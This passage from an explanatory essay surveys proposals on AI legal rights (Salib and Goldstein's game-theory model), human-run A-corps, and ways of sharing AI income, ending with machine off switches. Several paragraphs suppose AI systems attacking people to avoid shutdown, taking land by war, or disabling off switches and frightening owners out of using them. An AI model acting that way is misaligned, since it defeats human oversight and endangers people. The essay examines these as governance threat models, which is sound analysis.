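| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, humans get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. The AI has the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each.

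Salib and Goldstein argue that promising not to switch AI systems off wouldn't solve this, because people could break the promise later and any benefit to the AI would come at people's expense. A peace treaty wouldn't help much either, because after a war there might be nobody left to sue. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then trade a cancer cure for computing power. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would gain from it.

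If future trade is worth 4 to each side in the example, each gets 7 from mutual peace and still only 5 from attacking a peaceful partner, so neither wants to attack first. But fighting back is better than doing nothing, so peace lasts only while each side expects it to last. Rights also make punishment possible, because a fine can't deter an AI that owns nothing and already expects to be shut down.

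All this depends on how much people have to offer. If trade were worth only 1 in the example, peace would yield 4 and attacking would yield 5, so both sides would be back in the dilemma. Salib and Goldstein answer that, because of comparative advantage, even an AI that is better than people at everything might hire them for simple tasks to free its own time for more valuable ones. That makes sense for a surgeon who hires a typist, because the surgeon's time is limited. But an AI can run another copy of itself, so, as in Restrepo's model, a person could earn no more than the copy would cost. People might still own land or minerals that an AI wanted, but an AI that won a war could take those.

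The proposal is therefore most useful for AI systems whose goals partly conflict with ours, that can do serious damage but can't win without heavy losses, and that courts can still reach. Fully aligned systems would keep the peace without this incentive. Assadi thinks rights could also improve alignment. If AI systems could keep their wages, companies would recover the cost of training only from systems that wanted to repay it, which would give companies a commercial reason to build such systems.

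AI systems that can own property can also accumulate it, which could speed up relative disempowerment. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) suggest a compromise called the A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. An AI would need the company's digital certificate to sign a contract or spend money, so a court could trace each action to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues answer the objection that A-corps might come to dominate the economy by arguing that governments could tax them and voters could restrict them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters would keep such power.

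The US states of Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that software helps to govern, but Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids public bodies to recognise an AI as a legal person. The law also covers animals, plants and bodies of water, so a river in Utah could not get the legal personhood that New Zealand gave the Whanganui River.

### Who can stop the machines?

Trammell and Ho compare ways of sharing the income from AI by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces it. From least control to most, the arrangements are:

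| Arrangement | What citizens control | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing, since owners choose whether to give | Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it |
| Basic income | Votes for a government that taxes owners | Many trials, but no permanent national scheme |
| Public wealth fund | Votes for a government that is also a shareholder | Alaska pays residents a dividend, and Norway uses its fund for public services |
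| Capital grants | Shares of their own, perhaps with voting rights | The United States has approved small grants for newborns |
| Capital grants with off switches | Machines that they can stop themselves | A thought experiment |

Basic income has the best-known supporters, including Elon Musk and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Growiec and colleagues describe a 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project under which companies would buy permits to build robots and computing hardware, and citizens would share the revenue. Like a basic income, it would give people money but no direct control.

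A public fund has one advantage over a tax because a shareholder can collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. But citizens still depend on the politicians who manage the fund. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year.

Capital grants avoid that problem by giving people shares in their own names. A 2025 American law provides $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. If that grew by 7 percent a year, it would be worth about $3,400 after 18 years. Withdrawing 4 percent a year would then provide an annual income of about $135, far too little to live on.

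A government could instead give people cash and let them decide whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho list several reasons this might not be enough. Some people would save too little or invest badly. Wide ownership might also protect people who own nothing, because if a few people owned most of the world's robots, they could use them to dominate everyone else.

Even a shareholder needs a court to make her company pay, but with an off switch she could act on her own. Suppose her machine produces 10 coins a year and she receives 3 of them. A manager who stops paying her gains 3 coins if she can do nothing about it, but loses the machine's whole output if she turns it off. Once the payments stop, she has lost her income whether or not she turns the machine off, so her threat is believable. Like a strike, turning off the machine withholds something others need, so an off switch would restore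 a power people lose when nobody needs their work.

Trammell and Ho acknowledge that such switches could be extremely dangerous if badly designed. An angry owner might shut down a hospital's power supply, or a hacker might turn off thousands of machines at once. Switches would also be useless against an AI that could disable them or frighten people out of using them. They would have to be built into new machines as well as old ones, or the share of the economy that people could stop would shrink every year. Companies are unlikely to install them voluntarily, so people would probably have to demand them while governments still needed their work, taxes and votes.
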